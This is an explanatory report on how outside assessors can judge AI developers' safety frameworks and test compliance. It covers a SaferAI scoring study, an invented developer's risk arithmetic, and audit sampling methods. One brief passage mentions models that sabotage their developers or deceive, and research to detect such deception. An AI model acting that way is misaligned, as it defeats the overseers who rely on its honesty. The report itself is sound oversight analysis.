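- **Screening staff.** OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer could misuse such a veto to keep out a tough critic, so the assessor should disclose any rejections.
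- **Splitting the team.** Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Their colleagues then have to rely on their judgement.
- **Using AI as a filter.** The same proposal would let AI systems summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. METR's experience with AI agents is a reason for caution, because a summary that omits a key detail looks much like one with nothing to omit.
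- **Delaying publication.** Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. This is sensible for a broken filter, provided the delay has a fixed end.

Brundage and colleagues also note that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers who test their defences. This practice weakens the claim that secrecy makes deep review impossible. The comparison has limits, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole product and the developer can't take it back.

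However, few of the disputed questions require an assessor to hold the weights. An assessor can read usage logs or interview an engineer in a locked room without taking copies. Security is a good reason for the developer to control where assessors work and what they take away, but a much weaker reason to choose whom they talk to. The intellectual property exception is the easiest to abuse, because almost any detail of how a company trains its models could qualify.

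When a developer withholds something, the assessor should say so next to the finding it affects. Transluce plans to document the conditions it works under using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions evaluators should have. For Larkfield, an AAL-2 finding might read: "According to both the logs and the interviews, testing ended on April 9, three days before the first logged use of the finished model. Five engineers used an unfinished version on April 2, and Larkfield's framework does not specify whether that counts. We asked for the team's internal messages from March and April, and Larkfield refused, so we cannot rule out earlier use that the logs did not record."

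## Judging whether a framework is adequate

An assessor with full access to a developer's records still needs a standard for judging its safety framework. The result of the review depends on how much risk is acceptable, which developers rarely state clearly, and on whether the promised safeguards are strong enough to keep risk within that limit.

### Linking safeguards to an acceptable level of risk

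Stelling and colleagues expect a framework to contain four connected parts:

- a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the developer will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity
- a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability
- a key control indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks that get past a filter
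- a risk model, which traces step by step how the harm could happen and explains why safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk below the tolerance

When the first indicator reaches a set value, the second must reach a matching value, and a developer that can't achieve this pauses.

So far, Larkfield, the invented developer, has a threshold for biological weapons but no risk tolerance. Suppose it now writes a complete version. All the numbers are invented.

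| Part | Larkfield's figure |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Less than a 0.01% chance each year (1 in 10,000) that help from a Larkfield model leads to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Key risk indicator | The share of volunteers with basic training who can plan a set of difficult but harmless laboratory tasks. Without the model, 2% succeed. The threshold is 10% with the model. |
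| Key control indicator for the filter | At most 1% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon succeed |
| Key control indicator for security | At most a 1% chance each year that someone steals the model's weights |

The risk model starts with an estimate by Larkfield's experts that 50 people a year would seriously try to use the AI model for an attack. At the threshold, an AI model without safeguards would help an extra 8% of them, or four people, complete the planning. The experts think one in 1,000 of those people would go on to obtain the materials, make the weapon and kill at least 1,000 people. The yearly risk without safeguards is therefore 50 × 0.08 × 0.001 = 0.004, or 0.4%, which is 40 times the tolerance.

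The filter reduces this to 1% of 0.4%, or 0.004%. A thief could publish a copy without the filter, which would bring back the full 0.4%. The chance of a theft is 1%, so this adds another 0.004%. The total is 0.008%, just under the tolerance.

The assessor can now challenge the argument one number at a time. If 500 people a year would try to misuse the model, instead of the estimated 50, the remaining risk is 0.08%, eight times the tolerance, and no test of the model would reveal the error in the estimate. If 18% of volunteers succeed with a stronger model's help, the increase is 16 percentage points instead of 8, and the remaining risk doubles to 0.016%, also above the tolerance. Larkfield therefore needs a second, stricter pair of thresholds for stronger models.

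The filter's 1% limit also determines how much testing is enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, testers need about 300 independent attempts with no successes. After 50 failed attempts, they could rule out only success rates above about 6%. The calculation leaves out the version for approved biology laboratories, which has no filter. Only 0.002% of the tolerance remains to cover a stolen laboratory login and everything else that Larkfield hasn't counted.

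A filter is little help against a model that sabotages its own developer. For that danger, Stelling and colleagues want "assurance processes", which provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. One example is research into a model's internal workings that could detect deception.

### What twelve frameworks contain

The study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, is a detailed attempt to measure real frameworks against this ideal. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. The team scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and published its reasons for each score, along with suggested improvements. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

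The scale has seven steps:

- 0%: the framework doesn't mention the practice
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the practice
- 25%: it covers the practice partly, with few details
- 50%: it covers the practice moderately well, with important gaps
- 75%: it covers the practice well, with minor gaps
- 90%: it covers the practice excellently and in full detail
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard

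Each criterion has a weight, and the criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers finding the dangers. Risk analysis and evaluation covers the tolerance and the paired indicators. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks on whether they keep working. Risk governance covers who decides and who can challenge them.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
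|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
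| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best text that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a developer other than the five that the study considers the leaders in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Smaller companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they don't yet have models that would require them to keep those promises.

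None of the twelve frameworks contained a complete argument like Larkfield's. All twelve scored 0% on stating a risk tolerance as a numerical severity combined with a probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated the highest probability of such harm it would accept. No developer scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a cap on the attacks that get past a filter.

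The other dimensions also had large gaps. Most developers watched for two to four known dangers, but none scored above 10% on searching for unknown ones before release. Developers described safeguards against theft much more precisely than safeguards against misuse. Amazon's security text scored 74% and named particular encryption standards, while no developer scored above 40% for its misuse safeguards. The median score for assurance processes was 6%.

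Stelling and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses have different causes. For most governance practices, at least one developer already has a good version, and companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking. Low governance scores may therefore mean that developers haven't adopted practices that already exist. In risk analysis, even combining the developers' best practices yields a score of only 39%, so the necessary methods may not exist yet. An assessor therefore has good reason to be stricter about a missing risk committee than about a missing probability estimate.

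### One criterion for two developers

To meet scoring criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, a framework has to state the most risk that the developer will accept for each danger. A description of an unacceptable scenario is enough, even without numbers.

Meta received 75%. Its framework lists six catastrophic outcomes that the company says it must prevent, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. One is widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. The scorers treated this list as a tolerance, although Meta doesn't call it one. Meta lost marks because it didn't define "widespread" or give the number of victims. The scorers also wanted Meta to keep its tolerance separate from the indicators that show how close a model is to exceeding it.

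Google DeepMind received 10%. It set thresholds for when a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", but didn't define severe harm. It promised to reduce risk to an "acceptable" or "appropriate" level without explaining either word. For misaligned models, it called its thresholds exploratory and set no limit on acceptable risk.

The scorers' reasons are convincing because an outsider could use Meta's list to argue that a particular model was too dangerous, but couldn't do the same with "severe harm". The criterion carries about 2.3% of the total weight, so the 65-point difference accounts for about 1.5 points overall. Meta led Google DeepMind by one point, so without this judgement Google DeepMind would probably have ranked above Meta.

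All these scores describe texts from 2025, some of which have since changed. The study gave 34% to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, so that score doesn't apply to its current policy. A revised edition of the study, which cites sources from March 2026, mentions version 3 but keeps the old score. The study also marked Google DeepMind down for having only one grade of threshold for most dangers, but the company's 2026 framework has both a "Critical" grade and a lower one. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that it can track changes. An assessor should look for a newer edition before quoting any of these scores.

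### When a safeguard is optional

Vague wording lowered many of the scores, because Stelling and colleagues gave "we may" fewer marks than "we will". They found optional wording at some of the most important points. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system that posed "material and unjustifiable" risks. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for models with High capability, without promising to use them. G42 would seek outside experts' advice on its capability and safeguard assessments only "as deemed appropriate".

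Developers can also retain discretion by postponing the details. Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme but didn't say what the audits would involve. Google DeepMind described a flexible process for choosing safeguards as risks appear.

A third kind of flexibility makes one developer's standard depend on what others do. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so if a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model might no longer reach the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. Such clauses could lower standards across the industry, since each developer that lowers its own gives the others a reason to follow. The Frontier Model Forum argues, however, that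 fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

Developers have good reasons to keep their frameworks flexible. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models, and a developer that promises a specific one may have to keep using it after finding something better. Some people also argue that rigid commitments can distort a company's risk assessment, because a finding of danger automatically triggers burdensome action. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help the company learn. It is much less suitable when regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the text, as under California's law.

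An assessor can handle optional wording by reading every "may" as "will not" and then judging whether the framework is still adequate. If Larkfield promised the filter but wrote only that it "may" protect the weights, the assessor could no longer rely on the 1% limit on the chance of theft. With a 20% chance of theft, the yearly risk would be about 0.08%, eight times the tolerance. Larkfield could fix this by promising to meet the 1% limit and leaving its engineers to decide how.

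### How far to trust the scores

An obvious objection to the study is that it scores what developers write rather than what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. A careful company could also score lower than a careless one that wrote a longer document.

Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose this limit deliberately. Their first ratings, in 2024, counted every public document, which favoured large companies because they publish more. It was also hard to tell whether an old research paper described a lasting practice. For example, Anthropic had written in 2022 about open-ended attempts to find problems in its models, but that didn't prove it would do the same with its next model. They also say they chose practices that developers ought to commit to publicly.

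For an adequacy review, this reply is sufficient, because whether the developer follows its framework is a matter for a compliance review.

More seriously, the study mainly scores whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good. If Larkfield raised its tolerance from a 0.01% chance of a mass-casualty attack each year to 10%, it could still get high marks for stating a number. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a developer could also set its capability thresholds too high or choose an incompetent auditor without losing marks. They say judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. Judging the safeguards does require that evidence, but anyone can see from the framework's text alone that a 10% tolerance is far too high.

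The weights are also judgements. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 32%. The paper responds to concerns about subjectivity by noting that several people checked the scores and that readers can examine the published reasons. That helps with individual scores but doesn't show that the weights are right. The broader finding that scores are low is more secure than the ranking, because no developer reached 50% in any dimension and so no reweighting could lift one above 49%.

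SaferAI isn't an entirely neutral scorer either. It helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and three of the study's six authors also worked on the 2025 proposal that supplied the criteria. The study discloses SaferAI's work on G42's framework, and readers can check G42's scores against the quotations.

Finally, the criteria may be too demanding. They draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents and near misses. Nobody has comparable data to support Larkfield's estimate that one in 1,000 people who complete the planning would carry out an attack. A developer that had to supply such a number might invent one, and readers might trust it more than they should.

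Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field and call their standard aspirational. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI developers need to decide more in advance than those industries did, because some of the worst harms might be irreversible and leave no chance to learn from them. Readers who reject the comparison can use the 54% figure instead, which is based only on what AI developers have already written, though it still depends on the same scoring criteria.

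These replies justify asking for a tolerance more than asking for a precise estimate of risk. Larkfield can decide on a tolerance without any accident data, but the estimate that 50 people a year would attempt an attack is a guess. Writing it down is still useful because an expert who thinks the figure is 500 can say so. However, Larkfield should give a range and show whether its safeguards would be enough at the high end.

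### Other yardsticks

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose a method that pays more attention to the quality of a framework's reasoning. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders apply them:

- Effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness).
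- Adherence: how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely the company is to meet them (compliance), and whether the responsible staff have enough power (empowerment).
- Assurance: whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them (transparency), and whether third parties examine the framework (external scrutiny).

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. A framework earns an A if any further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes, and an F if almost every part needs to improve. Only the two effectiveness criteria belong to an adequacy review. For credibility, graders look for a logical path from the framework's parts to an acceptable level of risk, so they could reject Larkfield's 10% tolerance. They also don't have to treat the best current practice as good enough. Alaga and colleagues suggest that under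 the ideal framework, nobody might train frontier models until there is a formal way to verify that they are safe.

This freedom makes the grades harder to reproduce. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the criteria are difficult to measure objectively, that the six grades may be hard to tell apart, and that the rubric gives equal weight to criteria that probably aren't equally important. The rubric also contains no example commitments for a developer to copy. They propose three ways to apply it: outside researchers could fill in a survey, experts could grade separately and revise their grades after a discussion, or auditors could grade with access to confidential information and key staff. The sample grades in their paper are only illustrations.

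Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework that scores high on their criteria would also do well on broader rubrics like this one. Often it would, but a framework with a very clearly stated but reckless risk tolerance could do well on several of their criteria and fail on credibility. An assessor could use their 65 criteria to find what a framework is missing, then use the rubric to judge what it contains.

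The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, is broader still. Its winter 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six domains and covered safety practices beyond the framework. It rated Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI rated Meta higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments in its framework, but broader ratings also count material such as safety research and model cards. The index is therefore more useful for comparing companies' overall safety work than for deciding whether a particular framework is adequate.

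International standards are a more established source of criteria. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five developers' frameworks with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO 14971 for medical devices. It finds that frameworks often don't explain how the developer defines risk, why it chose its thresholds, or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. Standards cover these points more systematically. They also separate the managers responsible for risk from the people who oversee them, and require the company to provide enough resources for risk management.

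Frameworks do better than risk management standards on some points. They name specific dangers and thresholds, and some provide for outsiders to test the safeguards, which the standards rarely mention. The standards are often abstract, their writers didn't have frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews them only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches. Several of them work at SaferAI, so their agreement with Stelling and colleagues about linking thresholds to risk isn't fully independent.

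ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation runs its processes to meet its quality objectives, not whether its safety framework is adequate. Risk management is only one part of the standard, so Ziosi and colleagues left it out of their detailed comparison. If Larkfield held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an assessor could take it as evidence of orderly management, but not as evidence that 1% is the right limit for the weapons filter.

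*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the general guidance to large AI models. It builds on ISO/IEC 23894 and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency. It sets out nine minimum steps for developers, including setting risk tolerances, identifying foreseeable misuse, and tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. An assessor could use these steps as a first check. A framework without a risk tolerance would fail immediately, and the assessor wouldn't need to decide between a score of 25% and one of 50%.

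### Who decides what is acceptable?

None of these yardsticks determines how much risk the public should have to accept. Alaga and colleagues note that, without a universal standard, each developer decides for itself. If ten developers each adopted Larkfield's tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, together they could create a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1% over a decade. Most of the people who would bear that risk have no say in Larkfield's decision.

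Stelling and colleagues looked for signs that twelve developers had consulted the public or regulators about their risk tolerances. Eleven scored 0%, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and industry forums. All twelve scored 0% on explaining why they accept more risk than other dangerous industries, if they do. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors a legal test that weighs the risk against a model's expected benefits but sets no fixed limit.

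Until a public body sets a limit on risk, an assessor should report two findings. The first is whether the safeguards would keep risk below the developer's own tolerance, which is mostly a technical question. The second is whether that tolerance is defensible, and here the assessor should state what it compared the tolerance with, such as the limits regulators set for nuclear plants. Larkfield could pass on the first and fail on the second. If the assessor combined them into a single verdict of "adequate", readers couldn't tell whether the assessor had examined Larkfield's tolerance or accepted it without examination.

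## Testing whether the developer follows its framework

Checking whether a developer has kept a promise is fairly simple when the promise is specific, such as a promise to spend fourteen days on testing. Most promises in safety frameworks are less specific, so the assessor first has to turn them into something it can check.

### Three methods

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of testing whether a developer follows its framework. A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe enough to use. Suppose a developer promises to keep its safety case accurate after release.

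In the first method, the assessor grades the promise as written, either as pass or fail or on a scale such as "compliant", "partially compliant" and "noncompliant". Outsiders can follow the result because each grade refers to a sentence in the published framework. The method also avoids the expense of preparatory work. But two careful assessors could give the same safety case different grades if one accepts yearly updates and the other expects an update after every incident.

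In the second method, the developer or a firm it hires breaks the promise down into controls. Homewood and colleagues give five for this example:

- two team members monitor the safety case
- the engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- staff review the threat model every quarter
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release

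The developer puts the listed controls into practice before the review. The assessor then tests a random selection and records any deviations. Banks and technology companies already use controls in this way. Staff get clearer instructions, and a failed control shows the developer what to fix. But the list takes work to write and needs revising between reviews, and rigid controls could slow the response to a new danger.

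A control can also be too easy to pass. Larkfield, the invented developer, could satisfy the first control by putting two names on a chart, even if neither person opened the safety case. Before testing anything, the assessor should check that passing every control would mean the developer had kept its promise.

In the third method, the assessor rates how mature the developer's processes are. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-level scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds:

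1. Reactive: the company makes few forecasts or none.
2. Repeatable: it has a written process and forecasts regularly, for example every quarter.
3. Defined and managed: it follows the process consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions about preparedness.
4. Sustained: it tracks the accuracy of its forecasts and regularly takes in outside feedback.
5. Optimized: its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters.

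The company sets a target for each process, often the third level, and complies if it reaches it. This encourages steady improvement, but it can hide a single serious failure. For example, Larkfield could have an excellent forecasting process and still skip the filter test on its most dangerous model.

The first method takes little effort and is worthwhile for a first review, or for a framework whose promises are already precise. Controls are worthwhile when the developer expects yearly reviews, because it can reuse most of the list, or when a promise is both important and hard to interpret. Homewood and colleagues treat the first method as the minimum and a light set of controls for key commitments as a more ambitious choice. They think maturity ratings are probably more than a compliance review needs, since compliance requires one pass mark rather than five levels. Ratings make more sense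 for a company that wants to improve a continuing process, such as forecasting or monitoring.

Many developers may have to build their controls almost from scratch. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they assessed 0% for involving internal auditors, the employees who would normally test controls before an outside assessor does.

### One commitment as two controls

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish risk analyses of certain models that only its own staff use. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

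The 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion. It sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion and doesn't specify who decides, so an assessor needs one control for the decision and another for the publication.

| | Control 1: decide | Control 2: publish |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff start using a new model | The company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks |
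| Owner | Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Deadline | 14 days after first use | 30 days after the determination |
| Evidence | Access logs, and signed and dated decisions | The signed decision and the published analysis |
| Test | Match every new model in the logs to a decision | Count the days between the two dates |
| Pass mark | A decision with reasons for every model, none later than day 14 | Every required analysis is public by day 30 |

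The trigger and deadline of Control 2 come from Anthropic's policy, but the other entries are suggestions. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a natural owner because Anthropic makes that person responsible for carrying out the policy. Because the 14-day deadline isn't in the policy, a developer that missed it would have a weak procedure but wouldn't have broken its promise.

### An invented year

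Suppose Larkfield copies Anthropic's promise word for word, adopts both controls for 2028, and releases four new models to its staff that year.

| Model | First use | Decision | Analysis published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 10 | January 18: risks not significantly greater | Not required | Passes |
| B | March 6 | March 15: risks significantly greater | April 7 | Passes, after 23 days |
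| C | June 5 | June 16: risks significantly greater | July 28 | Breach, 12 days late |
| D | October 2 | No record | None | Fails Control 1; the assessor can't apply Control 2 |

The late report on Model C is a clear breach because Larkfield promised it by an unambiguous deadline. The assessor still has to decide how serious the breach is. Auditors of management systems commonly distinguish minor failures from major ones, and the facts behind the delay determine which kind this is.

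Larkfield's experts finished the analysis on July 10, and its lawyers then spent more than two weeks arguing about redactions. The safeguards it describes were in place from June 16. Larkfield told its board about the missed deadline the day after it passed, and the report on Model B had been on time. This breach is minor because it was isolated, disclosed and had no effect on the safeguards. It would be major if the unpublished analysis had described a serious danger, or if Larkfield had held it back until after an important vote or sale. In either case, the assessor should record a breach, even if the analysis proved reassuring.

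Model D may matter more, although Larkfield hasn't missed any deadline in its framework, since the 30 days never began without a decision. The assessor should report that it can't determine compliance, then look at what the model was doing. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports always include internal models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Larkfield's logs showed that Model D did such work, the assessor would have good grounds to conclude that Larkfield should have analysed it.

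A real review would also have to account for changes to the framework. Six versions of Anthropic's policy were in force at some point between January 1 and early July 2026. Version 3.0, from February, required a Risk Report to cover every model publicly available when the report was published. Since July 8, a report has only had to cover models available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. A report published on June 20 would have broken the policy by leaving out a model released on June 10, but one published on July 20 could leave out a model released on July 10. The assessor needs a dated list of versions and should judge each event by the text in force on the day it happened.

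### How many records to check

An assessor can examine all four of Larkfield's models, but some promises produce thousands of records. Suppose Larkfield promises a background check each time it lets an approved laboratory use its model without the weapons filter, and it grants 2,000 of these exemptions in a year. The assessor picks some of the exemptions at random and looks for a record of the background check for each one.

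If a share *p* of the records contains a breach, each random record has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean. The chance that *n* records are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of records show a breach, the chance that 25 records are all clean is 0.95^25, or about 28%, so the assessor has about a 72% chance of finding a breach. With 59 records, the chance rises to about 95%. If the breach rate is lower, the assessor needs a much larger sample to have the same chance.

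| Share of records with a breach | Chance of finding one in 25 records | In 59 records | In 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

If all 59 sampled records show a check, the assessor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the exemptions lack one. But 5% of 2,000 exemptions is 100, so dozens of unchecked laboratories might still have the unfiltered model.

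When one breach could be catastrophic, the assessor should use software to check every record for missing documents and save random sampling for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the checks were thorough. If 2,000 customers have access to help with weapons, an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which would be excellent for ordinary paperwork, could mean that two of them are dangerous. A random sample of 300 would probably miss both.

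Random sampling also tends to miss a breach that occurs only in one decisive release. Suppose that Larkfield approves 200 model updates in a year and cuts the safety tests short only for its new flagship. A random sample of 25 has a one-in-eight chance of including that approval. The breach rate would be only 0.5%, even though Larkfield broke its promise when it mattered most. The assessor should examine every major release in full and sample only the routine updates. Selecting controls at random creates the same problem. If one of Homewood and colleagues' five controls has failed and the assessor tests two, it will miss the failure 60% of the time.

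A larger sample doesn't help when a breach is concealed, because the formula works only if the breach leaves a record among those the assessor samples. If an engineer switches off the filter for a friend's laboratory without filing an exemption, all 2,000 exemption records could still be perfect. The assessor can catch this by listing every account that ran without the filter and checking that each one has an exemption. The courts in the PIP breast implant case considered a similar check, comparing the manufacturer's purchase records with its design file.

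Employees may know about breaches that were never recorded, but may be unwilling to talk. Homewood and colleagues list reasons including fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, a financial stake in the next release and uncertainty about confidentiality agreements. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protection.

Recent events at OpenAI show why such protection matters. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers the company fired in the autumn, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI said it fired the three for violating its rules on sensitive information, and disputed the claim that their contact with outside evaluators was the reason.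 Whatever the reason, an assessor who interviewed OpenAI's staff soon afterwards would have to be cautious about treating their silence as evidence that the company was following its framework.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to investigate each report and to update its board every quarter on all of them, confirmed or not. An assessor could ask for the full list of reports and check whether its own tests would have found the same problems; if they would have missed most of them, the tests are too weak.

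### The reward for vague promises

The vaguer a promise is, the harder it is to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would have complied whether it consulted twenty experts or none. They warn that reviews of such commitments could become box-ticking exercises.

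Publishing the results could make this worse. If Larkfield makes twenty precise promises and keeps nineteen, while a rival makes twenty vague ones and keeps them all, a ranking based only on the share of promises kept would put the rival first. Larkfield's lawyers would then have a good argument for making its next framework vaguer.

Anthropic's own history shows how hard it can be to tell an improvement from a retreat. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its first policy:

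- It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts.
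- In one field, the evaluations weren't designed to establish the required safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic said that all four posed minimal risk. It explained that the three extra days had let its teams improve the tests, and that its methods couldn't support confident predictions about the safety margin. It then extended the interval from three months to six, replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement, and began tracking gaps in its testing techniques.

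These explanations are plausible. A short deadline can lead to rushed tests, and a company shouldn't have to claim more precision than its methods have. But a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify a three-month extension, and after the change a compliance reviewer would have had fewer breaches to find. The disclosure was valuable because readers could compare the old rule, the breach and the new rule. Without it, few outsiders would have known about the missed deadline.

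When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said it could have defined the safeguards for its most capable future models so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and published a roadmap of safety goals that aren't firm commitments. This is more candid than presenting weak safeguards as strong ones, but it leaves a compliance reviewer with fewer binding promises to test. The reviewer can still check the grades Anthropic gives itself on the roadmap. In April, for example, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned research projects and completed an internal report on its data retention policies.

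Homewood and colleagues suggest several remedies, including replacing optional wording with "if-then" commitments. Larkfield could change "we may consult outside experts" to "if our testers disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold, we will consult two outside experts before release". A developer that can't yet name its future safeguards could instead name the sources it will use to choose them, its method for deciding and the person who will put them in place. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote in 2025 that it expected its concrete security measures to "evolve substantially". It could have promised to review the latest security research every six months and to record why it adopted or rejected each measure.

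The reviewer can list every commitment that was too vague to test. A summary such as "twelve kept, one broken, seven too vague to test" would be more informative than a single percentage, and would remove most of the benefit a developer gets from careless drafting. Readers could also check whether the seven were still vague a year later.

Regulators could also require more detail in frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California must make early, because those choices will shape how the state manages risks for years. Regulators need enough detail to have something to enforce, but too much would tie developers to outdated tests. A reasonable compromise would be to specify dates, who is responsible and which records are required, but let developers choose the tests.

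None of these remedies would stop a developer from making a precise but weak promise, such as exactly one hour of testing. Anyone who publishes a clean compliance result should therefore also state whether the framework's adequacy has been reviewed.

### Reviews and allegations so far

Homewood and colleagues identified two developers, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi-based technology group G42, that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by 2025.

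Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to May 26, 2026, contains no result from a third-party compliance review. A review may still have taken place, because the current policy requires the company to commission one about once a year but not to publish it. By contrast, when the policy requires an external review of a Risk Report, Anthropic must ask the reviewer for a public report. The simplest improvement would be to apply the same rule to compliance reviews, with the public report giving at least the reviewer's name, the period covered and the number of breaches.

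G42 (2025) published its framework in February 2025 and said it included independent audits. According to the newspaper Aletihad, the company promised internal governance audits, annual external reviews of compliance, and a transparency report. The named members of the board that oversees compliance all held posts in the company, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk, so the external review is the main independent check. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* covers the company's governing bodies, its risk assessments and its attempts to break its own systems. The report is the company's own account, so outsiders who wanted to rely on the promised reviews would need the reviewer's findings.

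Outsiders have published assessments that touch on compliance. METR examined the reasoning in part of Anthropic's Risk Report, but not whether the company had followed its procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but urges it to reverse its weakening of the promise to pause and to replace descriptive thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. No company scored above C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), and the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". That criticism is about changes to the promises, and a company could deserve it without breaking any promise in force at the time.

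Anthropic may soon have an outsider in a better position to observe its compliance. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. An evaluator who attends meetings and talks to staff throughout the year could notice a missed step that an annual reviewer would not find. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. KPMG, a Big Four firm that could otherwise carry out a compliance review, has its own alliance with Anthropic. A favourable finding from either firm would need support from a reviewer without such ties.

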